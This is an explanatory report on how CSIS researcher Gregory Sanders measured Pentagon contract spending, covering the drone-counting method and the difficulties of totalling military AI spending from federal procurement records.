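# Gregory Sanders's contract-data methods and the measurement of Pentagon AI spending

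## Gregory Sanders and the records of Pentagon contract spending

Gregory Sanders is a defense procurement researcher who led contract-data work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. *Defense Acquisition Trends 2023* (Sanders, Sockwell and Buda, 2024) lists Sanders as deputy director of the Defense-Industrial Initiatives Group (DIIG), leading a team that analyzed what the United States and its allies buy for defense. Sanders has degrees in government and computer science, both relevant to the job. The team used the government's procurement records to calculate how much the Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the administration has also called the Department of War since September 2025) commits each year to categories such as aircraft, missiles and research. In July 2025, CSIS announced that DIIG had become the Center for the Industrial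 Base, with Jerry McGinn as director (CSIS, 2025).

Neither Sanders nor DIIG is known to have published a total for Pentagon spending on artificial intelligence. DIIG's 2018 report on AI, *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* by Sheppard, Hunter and colleagues, covers the workforce, data and policy that military AI depends on. Others have counted AI contracts. Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026*, for example, is based on a search for "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in contract descriptions. The closest model for AI in DIIG's work is a study of drones, another technology that the official codes barely cover. The group counted a contract if its product code, program code or description tied it to drones. Sanders has not published a version of this method for AI, so applying it to AI is an inference from the drone study.

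### From budget request to payment

Much of the confusion about military spending figures arises because people use "spending" to mean different amounts. Following a single purchase helps distinguish them.

The Pentagon asks Congress for money and explains the request line by line in its budget justification books. Congress appropriates a sum, which may be more or less than the request. A contracting office then signs a contract with a company. The contract has a ceiling, also called its potential value, which is the most it could be worth if the government took up every option and placed every order. The office also obligates money, which legally commits the government to pay a certain amount. At the start, this amount is usually well below the ceiling. Finally, the government pays the company as it does the work and sends its bills.

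Suppose the purchase is a system that picks out vehicles in satellite images. Every number in the table is invented.

| Stage | Invented amount | Where an analyst would look |
|---|---|---|
| Budget request | $100 million | Budget justification books |
| Appropriation for the year | $80 million | Act of Congress |
| Contract ceiling over five years | $300 million | Contract record, "base and all options value" |
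| Obligation in the first year | $50 million | Contract record, dollars obligated |
| Payment by the end of that year | $20 million | Budget and Treasury accounts |

A journalist could put any of these five numbers in a headline about what the Pentagon is "spending" on the system, and the largest is fifteen times the smallest. The ceiling is tempting because it is the largest number and is available on the day of signing. The Brennan Center's *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe* describes Pentagon awards of "up to $800 million" to four AI companies and an Army plan to buy up to $10 billion of software from the data company Palantir. The words "up to" mark both figures as ceilings, so neither shows how much the government has committed.

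DIIG mainly measures obligations, and its data show that treating potential value as money spent would overstate growth. CSIS's *Defense Acquisition Trends 2019* (2019) compared the two measures for other transaction agreements (OTAs), which are agreements, often for prototypes, that the Pentagon makes outside the standard procurement rules. Between fiscal 2017 and fiscal 2018, the potential value of these agreements rose from $11.1 billion to $26.8 billion, or about 141 percent, while obligations rose 81 percent. (The federal fiscal year starts in October and is numbered for the calendar year in which it ends.) Over three years, potential value grew 758 percent, about twice as much as obligations, which grew 352 percent. CSIS took the potential values as a sign that obligations would probably keep rising, but warned that the department would not use every option.

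A total of contract obligations will not match a budget total even when both are correct. Obligations are recorded in the year an office commits the money, even if the work takes several years. Sanders and Holderness (2022), in *Defense Acquisition Trends 2022*, traced much of a fall in Navy contracting to this timing. Obligations by the office that runs the F-35 fighter program dropped from $35.1 billion to $9.7 billion in one year because a large order covering several years of production did not recur. Some of the money also comes from outside the US defense budget. Sanders and colleagues reported that $65.8 billion of the $456.2 billion in defense contract obligations for fiscal 2023 was in contracts that included sales to foreign governments. That figure somewhat overstates the foreign share, since one contract can cover both foreign and American orders.

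### What a contract record contains

All this work draws on the Federal Procurement Data System (FPDS), the government's record of unclassified prime contract transactions. A prime contract is one that a company holds directly with the government. Each new award and each later change to it gets a separate entry, so an analyst has to add up many rows to get the obligations on one contract.

Most of an entry records who bought from whom, when and under which rules. Four of the fields on the FPDS list cover what the government bought.

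The *product or service code* classifies what was bought. Code 1550, for example, means unmanned aircraft. The *NAICS code*, from the North American Industry Classification System, identifies an industry rather than a technology, so a code for computer programming can cover almost any kind of software. The *program code* ties a transaction to a major defense acquisition program, one of the large weapons programs that the Pentagon tracks by name. Analysts can use it to total F-35 spending across many contracts, including those for engines, training and repairs, but not to total spending on a technology that has no such program. The *contract description* is free text in which the contracting office states what the transaction is for. A 2003 revision of the FPDS data dictionary lengthened this field from 1,000 to 4,000 characters, so the office has room for detail if it chooses to supply it.

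Spending is easy to total by code, but analysts can only separate the categories that the codes' designers chose to distinguish. Those categories also change. Research codes used to distinguish defense R&D by type of platform (aircraft, ships, space systems), but after fiscal 2020 they gave only the phase of research. *Defense Acquisition Trends 2023*, a late-2023 brief by the group at CSIS, reports that contracts in a residual category for other research and knowledge-based work rose from $48.9 billion in fiscal 2020 to $55.8 billion the next year. CSIS attributed part of the rise to the new classification rather than to a change in the Pentagon's priorities.

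Space contracts show how much such a change can alter a figure. The speaker notes to Sanders's (2023) slide deck, *Defense Acquisition Trends 2023*, put unclassified space contracts for fiscal 2022 at over $11 billion. The brief of the same title put them at $4.6 billion some months later. Both started from the same total of about $414 billion for all defense contracts. The two versions probably sorted research contracts differently after the codes stopped linking them to space, since CSIS attributed the lower baseline to the loss of detail. The figure fell by more than half even though space contracts are much more clearly marked than AI contracts.

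### How DIIG turned records into estimates

According to Sanders and Holderness, DIIG's usual method across its reports was to download FPDS data in bulk from USAspending.gov, the government's public spending site. The team joined these data to older Pentagon contract data, from a reporting form called DD350, to make a single database going back to 1990. Sanders worked on it with SQL Server, a database program, and the statistical language R. The group also put its CSIS lookup tables, which translate FPDS codes into broader categories, online so that outsiders can see how it sorted a code and challenge that choice.

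The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs FPDS, shut down the system's public search page on February 24, 2026 and moved contract searches to SAM.gov, the federal site for companies that do business with the government. Searching there requires an account, which anyone can open, according to GSA's *Contract Awards in SAM.gov*. The data also remain available without an account on USAspending.gov, according to GSA's *FPDS.gov Decommissions on February 24, 2026* (2026), so DIIG's method of getting the data in bulk still works. People who wrote programs to pull records from the old system's automatic feed have more work to do, because a notice from August, *Contract Awards Data and Searching Now in SAM.gov* (2026), scheduled that feed for retirement later in fiscal 2026.

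Agencies report OTAs separately from ordinary contracts, so DIIG downloaded them separately from SAM.gov. It considered the data reliable only from fiscal 2015 on. Leaving OTAs out would be a serious mistake in a study of new technology. Sanders and colleagues found that the Pentagon obligated $13.6 billion through prototype OTAs in fiscal 2023, up 30.4 percent in a year. R&D contracts and prototype OTAs together came to $56.8 billion, so a search of contracts alone would have missed about 24 percent of the money. Sanders and colleagues write that "over 3 in 10 dollars" of R&D or prototype spending went through OTAs, but that fits the ratio of OTA money to R&D contracts ($13.6 billion to $43.2 billion) better than it fits OTAs' share of the total. Since fiscal 2020, over 90 percent of OTA obligations have gone to vendors with significant participation by firms outside the traditional defense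 industry. If AI companies new to defense follow that pattern, which is an inference, a count without OTAs will tend to miss them in particular.

OTAs peaked in fiscal 2020 largely because the Army used them for the government's response to Covid-19, so a large OTA total does not prove a surge in military technology.

The group sorted contracts into eleven *platform portfolios*, such as aircraft, ships and submarines, land vehicles, space systems, and ordnance and missiles. None of the eleven is for AI. Software that the Pentagon buys separately falls mostly under electronics, communications and sensors, and Sanders and Holderness put prime contracts for this software at $10.4 billion in fiscal 2020. They added that this was only a portion of military software, because much of it is bought as part of larger weapon systems, without a separate contract.

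Finally, DIIG removed inflation by converting each year's obligations to *constant dollars*, the dollars of a single chosen year, using price indexes from the White House budget office. In fiscal 2022, defense contract obligations rose from $387.1 billion to $414.4 billion, an increase of 7.0 percent before inflation adjustment. CSIS calculated that the increase after inflation was 0.1 percent. The base year also matters when comparing reports, because the same obligations come to a larger figure in a later year's dollars. Sanders and Holderness give contract obligations for fiscal 2020 as $421.3 billion in 2020 dollars, while the later brief gives $467.1 billion in 2022 dollars.

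### What the records leave out

FPDS covers unclassified contract actions above the micro-purchase threshold, the limit for very small purchases. Leaving out small purchases hardly affects a total in the billions, but leaving out classified contracts does, and nobody can tell from public data by how much. Sanders and Holderness noticed that space contracts had for years grown more slowly than defense contracts overall, even though space was a priority in the defense strategy of the time, and suggested that classified spending was part of the reason. They made a similar point about the Air Force, whose contract total stayed flat in fiscal 2021 while it worked on secret programs. In both cases, classified spending could have grown without appearing in the public records. The same caution would apply to military AI, some of which serves intelligence work.

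Subcontracts are another gap. When a weapons maker hires a smaller firm to write part of its software, the obligation appears in FPDS under the weapons maker's name and the prime contract's codes. SAM.gov has subaward reports separately, but adding them to the prime contracts would count the same dollars twice.

The public also gets defense contract data late. Sanders and colleagues published their paper at the end of April 2024, seven months into the fiscal year, and could chart that year's contracts only for October and November. The CSIS brief mentions events of November 2023, but its data stop in March of that year. Some of the lag came from DIIG's own work matching vendors to their parent firms, which it had to do to compare companies. It did this for every vendor identifier with $250 million in a single year or $1 billion over the whole period, and it had not finished for the second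 half of fiscal 2023. A delay of some months matters more for AI contracting than for a slow-moving category like shipbuilding, because AI contracting is growing quickly and a total that is half a year old may already be far too low.

FPDS had no field for some of the facts the group wanted, so it had to construct its own labels. One such label was for "nontraditional" defense contractors, whose legal definition depends, roughly, on whether a firm has recently held Pentagon work under the full defense cost accounting rules. Sanders and colleagues counted a vendor as nontraditional in a given year if none of its contracts came under those rules. They used the FPDS field on cost accounting where it existed. For orders placed under larger contracts, the field had stopped in fiscal 2011, so they worked out from the regulations whether the rules would have applied, using the 2018 regulations for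 every year to keep the task manageable. Their estimate for fiscal 2023 was $94.7 billion. The paper describes the estimate's weak points, including a troubling number of exemptions that the team could not explain.

No field in the contract data identifies "open systems", designs with published interfaces that let other companies supply parts. Sanders and colleagues saw no simple way to measure their adoption. The best available indicator was a count, from Sanders's earlier work, of budget lines that mentioned open systems or open architectures between 2017 and 2021. The count rose for the Army and, to a lesser extent, the Air Force, but a mention does not show how much money went to open systems or whether the Pentagon got one. They concluded that good measures were lacking and proposed that contracting offices report in FPDS, at the time of purchase, whether they are buying an open system.

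## How Sanders's team identified drone contracts

Drones were slightly easier to identify than open systems because FPDS had one product code for them, 1550, which covers complete aircraft but not research, repairs or other services. Sanders, Holderness and colleagues (2023) wanted a fuller figure for US government spending on drones. Much of their paper, *Rising Demands and Proliferating Supply*, is about the international arms trade, but it includes a count of American drone contracts from fiscal 2010 to fiscal 2021. A contract was counted if it passed any one of three tests, based on its product code, program code and description, an approach they call "layered labeling". Because one match is enough, adding a test can only raise the total, by including contracts that the other tests missed and any that the new test wrongly identifies as drone contracts.

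### The product code

Parts, accessories, and guided missiles converted to drone use have other codes, according to GSA's *Federal Procurement Data System Product and Service Codes (PSC) Manual* (2025). The drone code does cover practice targets, so they fall in the same category as an armed Reaper.

The contracting office gives each contract a single code based on what makes up most of the purchase. In GSA's example, a contract for $1,000 of lumber and $500 of pipe is coded as lumber. By the same rule, a contract for drones and several years of support would count entirely as drones if the aircraft cost more. If the support cost more, the contract would not appear under code 1550. The first error overstates drone spending and the second understates it, so they may partly cancel out in a total, but the absence of research and repair work always lowers the figure.

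### The list of programs

The team tagged the drone programs in FPDS by hand, as Holderness (2023) explained in the slides for *Rising Demands and Proliferating Supply*. Its list has 19 entries. Some are large, familiar systems such as the Global Hawk and the Reaper, and others are much older programs or practice targets.

The program-code test mainly adds contracts for research and major upgrades. For example, a contract to develop a new sensor for the Global Hawk might have a product code for general aircraft research but still be counted because of its program code. The test probably includes few contracts by mistake, since a contract for the Reaper program, for instance, is almost by definition a drone contract.

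Omissions are a bigger problem. Program codes are not designed to track sustainment, the work of keeping a system running, and Sanders and colleagues warn that the codes miss operation and maintenance contracts. Drones too cheap to be major programs have no program code, so searching by code omits them too.

### The search of descriptions

The team also searched the descriptions of transactions from fiscal 2010 to fiscal 2021 with $10 million or more in obligations. This search could find research and service contracts that had neither a drone product code nor a drone program code. Among the major service contracts whose descriptions the team read, a few paid companies to fly surveillance missions for the government. Far more were for maintaining the government's own drones.

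The $10 million cutoff made the search manageable but probably excluded some work by smaller firms. Sanders and colleagues counted 104 small and medium drone vendors in fiscal 2021, up from 60 in fiscal 2011. The 104 vendors received $376 million in fiscal 2021, an average of about $3.6 million each. A vendor of that size could be counted if it sold complete drones or worked on a listed program, but its other research and service contracts would often fall below the cutoff. The cutoff was also not adjusted for inflation, so the search included slightly smaller contracts, in real terms, in later years.

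Searching contract descriptions can also produce wrong matches, since a contract for equipment to shoot down drones may well mention drones. The paper does not list the search terms or describe a systematic check for such cases.

The choice of terms matters a great deal for contracts like the one for the MQ-25 Stingray, a carrier-based drone that refuels other aircraft. In August 2018 the Navy gave Boeing a contract with a ceiling of $805.3 million to design and build four Stingrays, according to the U.S. Navy's *Navy awards Boeing $805.3 million contract to design, build MQ-25A Stingray* (2018). The federal record of this contract, as reproduced in HigherGov's *N0001918C1012*, has a research code, AC14, instead of 1550. Its defense program is "None", and the Stingray is not on the team's list of programs either. The team could therefore identify the contract only from its description, "MQ-25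 EMD" (engineering and manufacturing development).

The Stingray contract's description contains neither "drone" nor "unmanned". The Stingray has its own category in the team's chart of drone spending, so the team probably also searched for the names of particular aircraft. A search for only general words would have missed the contract, on which the government had obligated $1.8 billion by April 2025. A December 2018 change to the contract obligated exactly $10 million, which would just meet the team's cutoff if the team applied it to single transactions.

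In the current manual, the code AC14 means administrative expenses for military research, which is an odd label for a contract to build aircraft. But the Navy awarded the contract in 2018, before GSA overhauled the research codes in October 2020, retiring 721 of them and introducing 155 new ones. AC14 probably meant something else when the Navy chose it, so an analyst has to look up older codes in the manual that was in use at the time.

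### What the count found

The figures below, from Sanders and colleagues, are obligations in billions of constant 2021 dollars. They include obligations by civilian agencies, which totaled $163 million in fiscal 2021.

| | Fiscal 2019 | Fiscal 2020 | Fiscal 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All drone contracts | 5.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| Products | 3.44 | 1.95 | 1.55 |
| Services | not given | 1.41 | 1.17 |
| Research and development | not given | 0.6 | 0.18 |

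The parts for fiscal 2020 and 2021 add up to about $0.1 billion less than the totals, and the paper does not explain the gap.

Over the full twelve years, products made up 69 percent of obligations, services 20 percent, and research and development 11 percent. By fiscal 2021, the services share had grown to about 40 percent, mostly because aircraft purchases had fallen so far. General Atomics, which makes the Reaper, accounts for more than half of the overall drop. Obligations to the company fell from $2.7 billion in fiscal 2019 to $1.4 billion in fiscal 2021.

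### Two checks on the figures

Sanders and colleagues say their totals are in line with an estimate by the Teal Group, an aerospace market research firm. Teal put the unclassified US military drone budget for fiscal 2023 at $5.4 billion. The contract total for fiscal 2019 is very close to that figure, but the total for fiscal 2021, the latest year they counted, is 44 percent lower.

The two measures also cover different things. Teal counted money for research and purchases but not for operations and maintenance, while the contract count includes maintenance. Without services, the contract count for fiscal 2021 is about $1.7 billion, or a third of Teal's figure. Some difference is expected because budgets should exceed contract spending, as Sanders and colleagues note in a footnote, and because drone budgets may have grown between 2021 and 2023. The comparison makes it unlikely that the contract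 totals are wrong by a factor of ten, but it is too rough to show whether the labels missed a third of the contracts.

Their other check was the share of obligations that went to research. A count based on code 1550 alone would contain no research contracts, because research has its own codes. The layered count put research at 11 percent of drone obligations, compared with 7 percent for other aircraft, 4 percent for land vehicles, 2 percent for ships and submarines, and 55 percent for space systems. Sanders and colleagues read the comparatively high share for drones as a sign that layering was overcoming the lack of a research code for drones.

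Sanders and colleagues are right that the program codes and descriptions identified research that code 1550 could not. But a high research share doesn't show that they found most of the research, because the share can also be high if the count misses other kinds of spending. They think their figure for services, which is $20 of every $100 counted, is probably too low. If the true amount of services were double that, the research share would fall from 11 percent to about 9 percent with no change in research spending.

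Whether drones look unusually research-heavy can also depend on one program, the Stingray. Research obligations for drones fell from $0.6 billion in fiscal 2020 to $0.18 billion in fiscal 2021, and Sanders and colleagues attribute both the high and the low to the uneven timing of Stingray contracts. In fiscal 2021, research was only about 6 percent of drone obligations, slightly below the long-run average for other aircraft. The Stingray cannot explain the whole twelve-year average, though, since research obligations were at least as high in fiscal 2012, six years before Boeing won the contract.

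The Stingray could also lower the share. Boeing's *MQ-25A Stingray cleared for low-rate initial production* (2026) says the aircraft was still in development in May 2026 but had Navy approval to begin production. Once the Navy orders production aircraft, much of the program's money will probably move from research to products, even if the Pentagon's interest in drone research stays the same.

### What the count leaves out

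Better labels would not have helped Sanders's team find the classified half of the drone budget. Teal estimated the fiscal 2023 budget for all military drones at $10.6 billion, of which only 51 percent was unclassified. Intelligence agencies, which have played a notable role in developing drones, do not report to FPDS.

As with space contracts, secrecy may distort the trend as well as the total. The Air Force was planning to retire the Global Hawk and the Reaper, which received most of its drone money, and classification limited what it could say about any successors. The 43 percent drop between fiscal 2019 and fiscal 2021 is therefore weak evidence that the government was losing interest in drones.

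The count also includes very little on loitering munitions, weapons that circle over an area until they find a target and then crash into it. The code manual did not mention them, and their programs were too small to have program codes, so Sanders and colleagues caught them only incidentally. In the same paper, they report, using data from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, that international deliveries of these weapons rose from 108 in 2001–2010 to 731 in 2011–2020.

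OTAs left a smaller gap in the data for drones than for new military technology in general. A backup slide by Holderness charts OTAs and commercial-style contracts for drones on a scale that reaches about $150 million a year for each military service, which is small compared with totals in the billions.

General Atomics, which received 40 percent of the obligations in the count, paid for the longer CSIS report on the same research, *Rising Demand and Proliferating Supply of Military UAS*. None of the three tests is specific to General Atomics, but they identify large, established programs such as the Reaper more reliably than the work of small newcomers, so the company's true market share may be somewhat lower.

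### Counting drones from the budget

Sanders had already studied the subject using budget data. Rose Butchart, Sanders, Jill Cheney and Sevan Araz wrote CSIS's *Reaching Farther, Risking Less* in 2021, also with support from General Atomics. They used budget requests from 1999 onward to track "remotely crewed systems", which include ground vehicles and vessels as well as aircraft. They counted a budget line only if it was entirely for such systems.

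This rule is nearly the reverse of layered labelling. The earlier count excludes any budget line that also has another purpose, whereas the later count includes any contract with at least one link to drones. The strict rule makes wrong inclusions unlikely and allows comparisons over many years. Budgets also include plans, which contract records cannot. For example, the 2021 request projected that Air Force purchases of these systems would fall to $29 million by 2025.

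For purchases, the two methods produce similar totals. The fiscal 2020 budget included nearly $2 billion for buying remotely crewed systems, and the contract count came to $1.95 billion for drone products. For fiscal 2021, the figures were $1.2 billion and $1.55 billion. This is a better test than the comparison with Teal because the years match, although the budget figures include some ground and sea systems, and the 2021 budget figure is a request that Congress could change.

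The contract count matches the budget less closely for research. The Navy's research budget for remotely crewed systems reached $1 billion in 2010. In the contract count, research never exceeded 17 percent of a year's obligations. If the $5.3 billion total for fiscal 2019 was the highest of the period, research contracts for all agencies together were at most about $0.9 billion in any year. This gap doesn't necessarily mean the labels missed contracts, because part of the research budget pays for work in government laboratories and some research money may have gone into contracts with product codes. Still, it suggests that the count is more likely to understate drone research than to overstate it.

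The budget method also misses some spending on early research, where a single budget line often pays for several technologies. It leaves out shared sensors and support equipment, vehicles that can operate with or without a crew, and most of the work of DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. CSIS considered DARPA's broad research topics the most important omission from its research figures. One of these topics, "Algorithmic Warfare", included Project Maven, which used AI to process images from drones.

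## Why AI is hard to find in contract records

Public records suggest that two of Sanders's three tests for identifying drone contracts would be of little use for AI. The product code test would find nothing, because FPDS has no code for AI, and the program code test would find little, because few AI purchases belong to a major weapons program. An AI count would therefore depend almost entirely on contract descriptions, which only supplemented the codes in the drone study.

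### Codes and programs

The military research codes no longer name the subject of the research, so research on AI has the same code as research on armor. The information technology codes in GSA's April 2025 manual are organized by the parts of a computer system, such as applications, networks, storage and security, and AI software can fall under several of them. GSA left spare numbers among these codes for future technologies and could use one for AI.

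Even then, the code would miss AI embedded in larger purchases. A missile with target-recognition software, for example, would still get a missile code unless the software cost more than the rest of the missile.

Program codes would add little to a search for AI contracts. The program field is "None" in the records of the Pentagon's best-known AI awards of 2025, to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. The Maven Smart System, Palantir's data and targeting software that grew out of Project Maven, is a likelier candidate for a code. The Pentagon's fiscal 2027 budget request includes more than $1.5 billion to give more users access to it (Vincent, 2026, *Pentagon's nascent BOND program informed Feinberg's new 'Funding Palantir' memo*). But a code for Maven would not identify any other AI spending. Analysts could also add up weapons programs that contain some AI, but most of the money in those programs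 pays for airframes, engines and maintenance.

### Missed contracts and false matches

A search of contract descriptions can miss contracts that pay for AI. It can also produce false matches, which are contracts that have nothing to do with AI or pay for it only in part. In the invented example below, an analyst searches the descriptions of five contracts for "AI", "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning" and, like Sanders's team, ignores anything under $10 million.

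| Invented contract | Obligated ($ million) | Spent on AI ($ million) | Counted by the search ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image-analysis AI | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| AI software described only as "licenses" | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Logistics support that mentions AI | 50 | 5 | 50 |
| Unrelated use of "AI" | 11 | 0 | 11 |
| Machine-learning prototype | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 105 | 49 | 73 |

The search returns a total of $73 million for AI spending, when the true figure is $49 million. It also misses most of the actual AI spending. Only $17 million of what it counts is AI, which is 23 percent of the search total and 35 percent of the true figure.

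Fixing only the false matches would move the total further from the true figure. If the analyst read the three matching contracts, threw out the unrelated one and counted only $5 million of the logistics work, the total would drop from $73 million to $17 million. A total can look reasonable because large errors happen to offset each other, and they may not do so the following year.

The $30 million software contract is the hardest to find because its description contains only the word "licenses", so a search for AI terms would miss it. The analyst would have to know that the product was AI and search for its name or its maker. Lowering the dollar minimum would bring in the $2 million prototype, but the analyst would have to check many more records.

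Unrelated matches are easier to deal with, because an analyst can remove most of them with a better search and some reading. "AI" can stand for avian influenza, and a careless search for the two letters anywhere in the text will match "repair", "training" and "aircraft".

Contracts that are only partly for AI are harder to count, because the record gives one amount for the whole job. For example, the Department of War's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025) lists $5.8 million in obligations for Echelon Services to do a year of work for the agency that oversees the Pentagon's contractors. The work includes data visualization, management consulting, and support for AI and machine-learning applications, but the notice doesn't break down the sum. Counting the full amount would overstate AI spending and leaving it out would understate it, so an analyst without the contract's internal budget can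 only guess at the AI share.

### Changing vocabulary

These errors would matter less for a trend if they stayed about the same from year to year. With AI they probably don't, because the words people use for the technology keep changing.

Suppose the Army spends $20 million a year on software that finds vehicles in images. Its contracting office calls the software "automated image recognition" in the first year, "machine learning" in the second and "AI" in the third. A search for "AI" would find nothing in the first two years and $20 million in the third, even though the Army bought the same software each year.

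Using the same word list every year gives comparable figures only if the list matches a constant share of AI spending. If real spending rises 20 percent while that share goes from 30 to 45 percent, the reported figure rises 80 percent (1.2 × 1.5 = 1.8), even with no false matches. A longer list helps with terms that are already in use, but an analyst who wrote one in 2018 would have had little reason to include "agentic". False matches may also increase if contracting offices start to mention AI in contracts where it plays a small part.

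A better check is to read a sample of contracts from each year, including some the search did not match, and estimate how much the search missed. The sample would have to be large, or come mainly from software and research contracts, because few Pentagon contracts involve AI.

Wording can also matter a lot within a single year. Kali Hays, a journalist at Fortune, went through public contract data for *The U.S. defense and homeland security departments have paid $700 million* (2024). By Hays's count, the largest Pentagon contract specifying AI since fiscal 2023 had paid $117 million to the technology contractor ECS. The description Hays quotes refers to "artificial/machine learning algorithms", so a search for "artificial intelligence" or "AI", the terms Brookings used, would miss this contract unless one of them appears elsewhere in the description.

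### The frontier AI awards of 2025

In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI for work with their most advanced models. Each had a $200 million ceiling, according to CDAO (2025). All four awards were other transaction agreements (OTAs) for prototypes, so a search limited to ordinary contracts would miss them.

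The Pentagon had obligated only about $8 million of the $800 million, or 1 percent. It obligated $1,999,998 to OpenAI in June, and the Department of War's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) lists the same amount for each of the other three companies. The rest depended on options that CDAO might never use, as Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* (2025) reported at the time.

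The OpenAI record, reproduced in HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, still showed obligations of $2.0 million at the end of March 2026. By then the Pentagon had extended the agreement by a year, to June 2027, and raised its potential value by one dollar, to $1,999,999. The $200 million ceiling appears in the Pentagon's announcement but not in the record's potential-value field, so even an analyst adding up ceilings would get about $2 million from this record. A dispute with the Pentagon may also leave Anthropic's ceiling largely unused. Fortune's *OpenAI in talks with Pentagon after Anthropic blowup* (2026) reported in February that the dispute had ended in the apparent cancellation of the company's contracts there.

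The other three records, HigherGov's *HQ08832590013*, *HQ08832590014* and *HQ08832590015*, also showed $2.0 million each as of August 2025. They list the vendors as Google Public Sector, Anthropic and AIQ Phase. The AIQ Phase record is almost certainly for the xAI award, since CDAO named four companies and the other three have their own records. A search for "xAI" as a vendor would miss that record.

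The descriptions are easy to match. Google's is "FRONTIER AI GOOGLE PROTOTYPE". But all four awards fall far below a $10 million floor, and their product code, DA10, doesn't distinguish them from ordinary office software because it covers any business software that the government uses as an online service.

US Cyber Command made an agreement with OpenAI in October 2025 for "AI PLATFORM TRAINING". HigherGov's *HB00012690001* lists obligations of $3.5 million for the agreement, which is coded under education and training. An analyst who searched only software codes would miss this money, which is more than OpenAI had received under its $200 million award.

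### The Army's agreement with Palantir

Later in July 2025, the U.S. Army (2025) announced an agreement that lets it and other parts of the Pentagon buy Palantir's commercial software for up to ten years, with a cap of $10 billion. The agreement has a guaranteed minimum, but officials did not disclose the amount, according to Defense-Aerospace's *U.S. Army Consolidates Software Buying Under $10B Deal With Palantir*.

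The government commits most of the money through separate orders, so an analyst has to find those and add them up. HigherGov's *W519TC25D0039*, a copy of the agreement's record as last modified in August 2025, lists $13.8 million in obligations, or about 0.14 percent of the ceiling. That was very early in the ten-year agreement, and Palantir's Pentagon business has kept growing. In an August 2026 memo, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg told officials to fund up to $243.9 million of Palantir services through March 2027. Vincent reports that the memo did not identify the products or where the money would come from, and that much of the information about Palantir's military pricing is said to be secret.

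The agreement's description refers only to Palantir's "commercial solutions". HigherGov's *W519TC25D0039-W9128Z25FA010* lists a $2.0 million order for "evaluation licenses" to be used in the financial operations of the Pentagon's IT agency, and its *W519TC25D0039-W911NF25FA022* lists a $2.6 million order for a "Palantir License". As with the invented contract for "licenses", none of these descriptions mentions AI. The two license orders also have different product codes.

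Searching for "Palantir" would find all three records, but it would also count all of the company's products as AI. The Army describes those products as a mix of data integration, analytics and AI tools, and the records don't show how much of the money went to each.

The agreement could also make Palantir's military sales appear to rise sharply in a count based on vendor names, even if the Pentagon bought the same software as before. It combines 15 prime contracts with 60 related contracts, including work that Palantir had done as a subcontractor. When that work moves to the new agreement, money that used to appear under other companies' names will appear under Palantir's.

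### The Maven orders

In 2024 the Pentagon gave Palantir a contract worth up to $480 million over five years to expand access to the Maven Smart System. Hays found that government records did not label the contract as related to AI. The only order under it at that point was a $70 million order for a new "user interface/user experience" for the system. The order exceeds a $10 million floor, so only its wording would keep it out of an AI count.

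Hays's analysis includes another Palantir contract, worth $91 million, for testing an approach to "artificial intelligence for defense cases". A keyword search would count that contract and miss the Maven order, although both paid Palantir for work on military AI or software built around it.

Adding "Maven" to the search terms might find the order, much as Sanders's team probably used the Stingray's name to find its contract. Searching by name works for systems the analyst already knows about, but it is less useful for measuring how much AI the Pentagon buys from companies that few people outside the department have heard of.

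The table compares the announced ceilings with the sums in the records.

| Award | Where the money appears | Announced ceiling | Obligations or orders | AI term in the description? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OTA record | $200 million | $2.0 million, March 2026 | Yes |
| Google, Anthropic and AIQ Phase | Three OTA records | $200 million each | $2.0 million each, August 2025 | Yes |
| Army agreement with Palantir | Orders under the agreement | $10 billion | $13.8 million, 2025 | No, in the agreement and two known orders |
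| Maven Smart System | Order under the 2024 contract | $480 million | $70 million order, October 2024 | No, in the wording Hays quotes |

A search for AI terms with a $10 million minimum would probably count none of these awards. The minimum would exclude the four OTAs, and the search terms would miss Maven and the known Palantir purchases.

### Contracts chosen by experts

Researchers can also have experts choose the contracts. CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, did this with Govini, a company that sells analysis of government contract data. Their collection includes 806 federal contracts that explicitly mention AI or machine learning, with $536 million in total spending since 2005. It covers civilian agencies as well as the Pentagon.

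That works out to about $665,000 per contract. The average is rough because some records give no payment amount, but it suggests that a $10 million floor would exclude the great majority of AI contracts. It might not exclude most of the money, because a few contracts are large. ECS Federal received more than $78 million through four of them.

Experts can spot an irrelevant use of "AI", and they can recognize a company whose main product is AI even when the contract description doesn't mention AI. CSET found 54 contracts with DataRobot, which sells a platform for building and running AI models. It also found 827 that mention Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing platform. Azure has AI tools, but many customers use it for storage or ordinary computing, so someone has to judge which of these contracts belong in an AI total.

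Expert selection is better at removing false matches than at finding missed contracts. CSET thinks its total is probably too low because it leaves out contracts that do not mention AI explicitly and analytic services in which AI is only one component. More than half of the $536 million was spent in 2022. Because CSET relies on explicit mentions of AI, it cannot tell how much of the increase in spending came from agencies buying more AI and how much from contracting offices using the term more often.

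The main drawback of expert selection is that other people have trouble repeating it. CSET used Govini's commercial platform, so an outsider with only the public data cannot rerun the selection. Two experts may also disagree about whether a data-analysis contract counts as AI, and the same expert may apply a looser standard a few years later. A keyword search is cruder, but anyone with the word list and the public data can see exactly which contracts it counts. Experts could make their selections easier to check by publishing the contract numbers with a reason for each choice. Outsiders could then challenge the contracts on the list, but they would still need to know which ones the experts had considered and rejected.

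## What published counts show about Pentagon AI spending

Neither Sanders nor DIIG produced any of the published counts of Pentagon AI spending. Three professors of business and management, including Gregory Dawson, produced the largest contract count, which they wrote for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank.

In May 2026, Brookings published an analysis of 1,743 federal contracts from September 2023 to March 2026 whose descriptions included "artificial intelligence" or "AI." The Department of Defense had 1,319 of these contracts. Their potential value, or ceiling, was $90.7 billion, 98.9 percent of the total for all agencies.

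Obligations were much lower, at $7.2 billion for all agencies together. Even if all of that was the Pentagon's, it had committed only 8 percent of the potential value of its contracts. The Pentagon's obligations were probably closer to $6 billion, assuming it accounted for the same 83 percent of the total as in the previous Brookings count.

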